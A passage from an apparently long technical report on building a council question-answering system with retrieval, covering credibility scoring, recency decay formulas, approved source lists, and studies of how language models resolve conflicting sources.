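A reliable page can contain a false sentence, and a weak page can contain a true one. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, therefore break documents into single statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10 in advance. It first checks whether the subject and object are real and then whether the relation between them holds. Albert Einstein and the Nobel Prize in Physics are both real, for example, but the statement that Einstein was the prize's first recipient is false. The system ranks statements by

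reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

where α sets the balance between the two. It then links the best statements into a chain of reasoning, because the test questions need two to four steps.

The researchers added one misleading document for each of 1,000 questions in three sets. The table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
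|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, no misleading document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Plain RAG | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Dropping documents a model rates as not credible | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG, credibility scores from a model | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal credibility scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

A single misleading document badly hurt plain RAG, and dropping suspect documents recovered much of the loss. Scoring statements added another 1.7 to 6.5 points, though part of that gain may come from the chain of reasoning. The gap between the last two rows is larger, since the method works very well when the credibility scores are right and much worse when it uses a model's own scores.

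A model that rates statements from what it learned in training would probably also do worst on new facts. The council's price rose last month, after the training ended, so the model has no basis for rating £35 above £20. It may give low ratings to true statements about other later events.

### Combining source and age

None of these methods accounts for a document's age. The simplest way to include it is to multiply by a factor that halves at regular intervals:

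score = similarity × source prior × 2^(−age/h)

Here h is the half-life, the time after which a document counts for half as much as a new one. Suppose a search finds a page from the curated corpus, a new blog post and a recent official notice:

| Document | Similarity | Source prior | Age | Score, h = 1.5 years | Score, h = 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated page | 0.80 | 1.0 | 3 years | 0.20 | 0.57 |
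| Blog post | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0 years | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Official notice | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.1 years | 0.63 | 0.66 |

With a half-life of 1.5 years, the curated page has gone through two half-lives, so its score is 0.80 × 1.0 × ¼ = 0.20 and it ranks below the blog post. With a half-life of 6 years, it keeps 71% of its original score and ranks well above the blog post. The two score equally when h is about 2.4 years. The notice ranks first in both cases, despite having the lowest similarity, because it is official and new.

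The half-life is in effect an exchange rate between currency and source quality. For two documents with the same similarity, the weaker and newer one wins once the other is older by more than

h × log₂(better prior / weaker prior)

For priors of 1.0 and 0.4, this is 1.32 × h, or 2 years with the short half-life and about 8 years with the long one. If a builder uses one half-life for everything, a blog must be the same number of years newer to match a more reliable source, whether the subject is prices or history.

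The half-life should therefore depend on the subject. If a fact changes at random λ times a year, the chance that it still holds halves every 0.69/λ years. The half-life is then about 3 weeks for a fact that changes monthly, 1.4 years for a charge that changes every two years, and 35 years for a telephone number that changes once in 50 years. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best decay rate ranged from 0 for stable medical diagnoses to 10 for political events. In its experiments, simply preferring the newest documents always did worse than using decay rates learned from the data.

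Some systems have much shorter defaults. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) reports a 30-day half-life in the agent software OpenClaw. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses 14 days and adds the terms instead of multiplying them:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age/h)

With these settings and no source prior, the blog post scores 0.90, the curated page 0.56, and the official notice 0.54. The notice ranks last because it is five weeks old, which is more than two half-lives. A two-week half-life may suit a stream of news, but it would be a poor choice for a council. Adding a recency score does have one advantage for settled facts, because an old document can lose at most 0.3, whereas repeated halving eventually takes its score close to zero even if it is still accurate.

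Freshness also doesn't have to decay at a steady rate. *Not All Memories Age the Same* computes it as e^(−(age/τ)^κ), where τ is the expected shelf life and κ sets the shape of the curve. When κ is 1, freshness decays exponentially. With a larger κ, it stays near 1 for most of the shelf life and then drops quickly, which suits a charge that stays fixed for about a year and then usually changes. If an editor knows the exact end date, a validity interval is better.

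All these formulas depend on the right date. A curated page's age should be measured from an editor's last check. If an editor had checked the three-year-old page a month ago, it would score 0.77 with the short half-life and rank first. For web pages, Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives each result's last update date, but an update may have changed only a menu or a photograph. Ahmed and colleagues report a consistent benefit from their date-aware reranker only for the case where the recorded dates are reliable.

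Weights also affect only the documents that the search has already fetched. The newest relevant document is often not among the closest matches, so *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* scores the whole collection in its freshness test. That is feasible for a few thousand leaflets but not for the web. Built-in search tools such as Anthropic's send results straight to the model, so the builder cannot reorder them. Weighting web pages requires a separate search step, like the gateway that DoorDash built.

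### The dispute over approved lists

Limiting a public service to approved sources improves reliability, but Einarsson and colleagues object that it gives editorial power to whoever maintains the list. They find this uncomfortable for a public body and in tension with open access to information. People also disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and it isn't obvious that a company selling AI models should decide.

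Their own study shows how this could happen. They took the list of preferred sites from the fact-checking project esbvaktin.is, which a doctoral student built with the help of language models. If the state-funded service had enforced that list as a filter, one student's classification would have decided which outlets it could cite before a referendum. A list of blocked sites might have looked just as partial. Only two of the cited outlets had nationalist-leaning audiences, and reviewers had flagged both, so blocking the worst-rated sites would have removed both from a debate about the EU. That might be right on quality, but many voters would see it as taking sides.

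Approved lists also reduce coverage. Even with the list in the prompt, 79% of citations were to unlisted sites, which a filter would have blocked. Reviewers had flagged only about 10% of the citations in the main run, so the filter would probably have removed many more acceptable pages than bad ones. The search might have found replacements on the listed sites, but for a small language it would often have found nothing.

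One alternative to restricting sources is to disclose them. OpenAI's search tool can return every URL the model consulted, which is usually a longer list than the citations. Anthropic's always gives citations, with up to 150 characters of the cited text. Disclosure lets outsiders audit a service, but it helps the person asking less, because readers vary in how well they judge websites and most won't open six links to check a price.

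With independent ratings, the institution that gives the answers does not judge the sources itself. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes a system that keeps only relevant documents from websites with a trust score of at least 0.7 in an existing set of ratings. Unrated sites get 0.0, the lowest score, which could exclude the council's own website and many others in small languages. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's prior of 0.35 for unknown sources is less strict, since an unrated page can still reach the model when nothing better exists.

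Users can also set the limits themselves. Einarsson and colleagues describe this as a lighter option, though they don't recommend any single remedy, and say that few mainstream systems offer it. ChatGPT's deep research mode is an exception. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes searches of specific sites, and according to an OpenAI help page, users can either restrict the research to sites they enter or prioritise those sites while still allowing the full web. Prioritising sites loses less coverage than restricting research to them, for the same reason that a source prior loses less than a filter.

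User-set filters suit a journalist or a doctor who knows which sources to trust. They also let people choose only sources they already agree with, though at least the council isn't making that choice for them. Einarsson and colleagues haven't tested any of these remedies on users. Most residents would probably never change the settings, so the council would still have to choose the default.

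## What models do when sources disagree

Filters and source priors determine which passages reach the model, but those passages may still contradict each other. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The term also covers contradictions between a passage and what the model learned in training, as when an outdated document leads the model to answer incorrectly a question it would have got right without the document. How a model should respond depends on why the sources disagree.

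### Three reasons for the same disagreement

Suppose a resident asks the council's system, "Do I have to pay to have my old sofa collected?" A leaflet in the curated corpus lists a charge of £20, but a page from live web search lists collection as free.

| What the web page is | Why the sources disagree | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| The council's own notice from last month, ending the charge | A newer fact has replaced an older one | "No, collection has been free since 1 November. An older council leaflet still lists £20." |
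| A forum post by someone thinking of the council next door | One source is wrong | "Yes, it costs £20," citing the leaflet and leaving out the post |
| A housing charity's argument that tenants owe nothing for a landlord's furniture, which the council rejects and no court has settled | The matter is in real dispute | "The council charges £20. A housing charity argues that tenants needn't pay for a landlord's furniture, and no court has ruled on it," citing both |

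The leaflet and the web page's short answer are the same in all three cases. The cases differ only in the page's author, date and reasoning, so a system that passes the model bare text removes the evidence the model needs to tell them apart.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (*DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, 2025) built a test on similar distinctions and added a case where sources only seem to disagree because each is right about something different. For example, a search for the world's biggest airport returns one answer by land area and another by passenger numbers. A good response gives both without presenting them as a debate.

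One dataset contains 458 queries with about nine Google results each, and annotators recorded whether and why the results differed. The results agreed for 161 queries. Of the rest, 115 involved real disputes, 115 had compatible answers, 62 involved outdated sources and only 5 involved false information. These counts don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches, because the queries came from sets known to produce conflicts.

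### How well models recognise the reason

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in that test, gave the right reason for 65.3% of the queries. The researchers also had models answer the queries, and another model judged whether each response handled the conflict properly. Only 59% to 68% of responses did, although 87% to 92% of the responses to questions with a single right answer contained that answer. For example, when asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model gave a 2022 figure of 258 and added that other sources put it above 260. The sources differed because the number had risen, to 279 by March 2024.

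Real disputes were the hardest kind of conflict for the models. A reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only 36.2% of them properly, and when it failed, it had usually given only one side or leaned heavily towards it. When told that the matter was in dispute, it handled 87.9% properly. Across all models and kinds of conflict, telling the model why the sources disagreed improved results by 24 points on average. Once the models knew which kind of answer was needed, they could mostly write it.

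In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the right reason for the conflict in 70.0% of them, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same run. They also tested 11 cheap classifiers that return probabilities instead of text. Ten did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or better. All 11 took under a second per query, so a builder could run one before every answer.

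It is less clear that this would improve the answers. With the correct reason in the prompt, the share of suitable responses rose by 5.7 or 7.4 points, depending on which model judged them. With a reason predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose by 3.7 points according to one judge and didn't rise according to the other.

Removing the publication dates made almost no difference to how well models recognised why sources disagreed. Khatri and colleagues think the models spot outdated pages from their wording, such as "former" or "as of". In Murshed's study, adding a year to each statement fixed most errors, but those statements contained no other clue to their age. A line in a price list has no such clue either, so a council should still show the model the dates.

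To test whether models detect false information, the researchers took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewrote one result for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised false information in 52.1% of the altered sets and reported no conflict in 28.1%. It also wrongly reported false information in 3.1% of the unaltered sets.

### Which sources models follow

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied whether the kind of source affects which claim a model accepts. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Their measure compares the model's choice with and without the names of the sources:

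source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | sources not named)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A rather than answer B. Suppose a model gives "£20" a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If it gives 65% once the £20 table comes from a government agency and the £35 table from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the no-source probability removes any preference for an answer that is unrelated to its source. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

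Overall, the 13 models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of them ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

That ranking would help with the mistaken forum post. But if a local newspaper reported that the council had abolished the charge, the ranking could favor the outdated leaflet because it comes from the government. The test did not vary the age of the sources, so it doesn't show whether a more recent date would outweigh this preference.

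Repeating a claim reversed the models' preference for the government source. When tables from two social media users contradicted one government table, all the models switched to the social media version, and the measure moved by 34 points on average. It moved by 30 points when one user's table appeared twice. When the table appeared once with both users named as its source, it moved by only 6 points and the models stayed with the government version. The repeated text seems to matter much more than the number of people behind the claim.

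A web search can easily return several pages that copy one press release. The corpus can also repeat text, because neighbouring passages often overlap and one leaflet may exist in several formats. A builder should remove these copies before the model reads them, but keep a record of who published each one.

Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2%. That largest drop, from 45.9 points to 9.55, came when a government source was compared with a claim that had no source, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The model chose between two tables without any reasoning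 step, so the method still needs to be tested on real pages and larger models.

### Dubious pages alone and beside a good source

*The SMeL Test*, a benchmark, compares how models treat an untrustworthy source when it is the only one and when a better source contradicts it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan. They gave each document a matching web address and, in the prompt, told the models being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources.

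In one task, only a dubious document contained the answer, and the model should have replied that it didn't know. In another, a reliable document gave a slightly different answer from the dubious one. In the third, the model had to write a summary based on a reliable and a dubious document that contained different facts, and it failed if it used anything found only in the dubious one. The table shows the error rates when the dubious document imitated 4chan and the reliable one imitated Britannica.

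| Model | Dubious source alone | Reliable source contradicts it | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

When given only a dubious source, every model erred more than 35% of the time, and most almost always repeated the source's claim. The same models usually chose the correct answer when a good source contradicted the dubious one. They can evidently recognise the better source, but they rarely reject a poor one when it offers the only answer.

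Summaries were in between, probably because nothing in the reliable document contradicted the dubious fact. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included in its summary a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction. Reddit-style documents influenced summaries far more often, affecting 57% to 87% of those by the OpenAI and Google models.

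Models also did worse on real news. Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted contradictory trivial facts, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into 413 pairs of articles from Reuters and unreliable sites. GPT-4o got 28.8% wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.0%. Most of Gemini's errors were refusals to answer, even though it could explain that Reuters was the more trustworthy source.

None of these tasks involved a curated corpus or live search, so applying their results to a combined system requires inference. A vetted passage probably protects the model from a bad web page when both address the same question. But a fallback system searches the web when the corpus has a gap, so the model may well see the bad page without a vetted passage to counter it. Such gaps were common in the Icelandic archive that Einarsson and colleagues tested.

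If the inference is right, a builder should filter web results more strictly when the corpus has no answer, even though the need for one makes it tempting to loosen the filter. When the corpus does have relevant passages, the system should keep them in the prompt beside the web results. This protection also carries a risk, since a stale leaflet could make the model reject a correct web page.

### Estimates that look rigorous

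When sources disagree about a number, the model can also settle somewhere between them. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models an office chat in which four people estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the key comparison, one analyst disagreed with the other three. The researchers measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

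index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

An index of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. If the others average 82%, the analyst's estimate is 49% and the model's is 55%, the index is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82.

The researchers then changed how the analyst supported the estimate. A bare claim had almost no influence, but a plausible description of a method with valid statistics had a lot. A third version kept the same method but gave impossible statistics, including a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 customers, when a sample that size would normally give one of about 3.5 points.

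When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the group chat, the impossible statistics had nearly as much influence as valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, then decided to give the analyst's figure significant weight.

The researchers also tried a prompt listing the exact statistical checks to make:

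| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

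Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-5.4, where a checklist cut the influence of the impossible statistics by nearly half and hardly changed that of the valid ones. But the checklist named the very flaws the researchers had planted, which someone building a system couldn't do for unknown web pages. The checklist also made two of the smaller models follow the impossible statistics more.

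In a combined system, the model might therefore favor a web page with an invented survey over a leaflet that gives only the council's figure. However, the chats were fictional, and the model had no information about which speakers had been reliable before.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models do better on some of these measures, but the differences between models are large. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, for a number, told them that a real news site gave a different one, and asked again. Newer and larger models were better at revising their answers towards the truth, but no better at revising them more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small.

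Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested more recent models in *What Counts as Evidence?*. In their scenarios, two sources support opposite answers, and one has a better record (7 of 8 earlier reports confirmed, versus 4 of 8). The researchers swapped the records and counted how often this changed the model's choice. They also tested how much the choice depended on which report described the later event.

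| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 44.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 68.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 25.3 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 87.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 99.8 points |

All five models could identify the source with the better record, but only some used this to choose an answer. GPT-6 Sol always chose the answer from the better source and almost always followed the later event, which is roughly what a council would want. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the records. A builder can't assume that a recent model will weigh sources well, and asking it which source is better doesn't adequately test this.

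Some models improve if the prompt repeats the relevant facts. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating each source's track record and other details before the question raised the effect of swapping track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Listing those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. Neither change had much effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The scenarios supplied a track record for every source, but web pages almost never include one, so the system would have to get it elsewhere.

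### Choosing, showing both or declining

The system can choose one answer, show both with their dates and sources, or decline to answer. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) argues for showing the disagreement, because an explanation of why the answer is uncertain may be more useful than one fluent answer.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether a response acknowledges such disagreement. A model splits the response into single claims and labels each retrieved document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

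count score = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

ratio score = average over claims of [contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)]

Suppose the answer is "Collection is free, and you can book by telephone." Two documents support the first claim and the leaflet contradicts it, while all three support the second. The count score is 1/2, and the ratio score is (1/3 + 0) / 2, or about 0.17. If the answer instead reads "Collection has been free since 1 November and cost £20 before that," the leaflet supports part of the claim, which counts as support, so both scores fall to 0.

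Asking GPT-5.4 mini for balance barely helped when it wrote reports from contradictory web pages. Its count score was 0.513 with a plain prompt and 0.502 with detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims. Telling a model which of its claims the documents disagreed about and letting it answer again helped more. This raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

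Having a model rate the trustworthiness of each document before the second attempt raised accuracy only to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer in 600. The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show that source quality is unimportant, because the questions are mostly about misconceptions and the ratings came from a model's own judgement. One failure shows why quality matters. A model first answered correctly that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and only importing and selling it are illegal, but changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

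ConflictScore treats all documents alike, so it penalises an answer that rightly leaves out a mistaken forum post as much as one that leaves out a real dispute. Optimising for it would push a system towards mentioning every bad page. Showing both sides can also make a false claim seem more credible, as it did with the Pravda stories. Cattan and colleagues report that models already hedge too often when sources agree or when one is out of date.

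Declining to answer is right when neither source can settle the question, but models may not do it unprompted. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of their 13 models gave it less than 10% probability, even when two tables contradicted each other and no sources were named. But Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes declined when one source was plainly better.

It therefore seems safer for the program to settle the clear cases before the model writes anything. If the leaflet's validity interval has ended and the council's price page has a newer figure, the program can give the model the new figure and its start date. If the leaflet is still valid and only an unrated forum post contradicts it, the program can leave the post out. The model would show both sides when two credible sources disagree and neither has the authority to decide, and give the resident a telephone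 number when the only evidence is weak. In every case, the program should also send the conflicting texts to an editor, because a correct answer doesn't remove the wrong price from the corpus.
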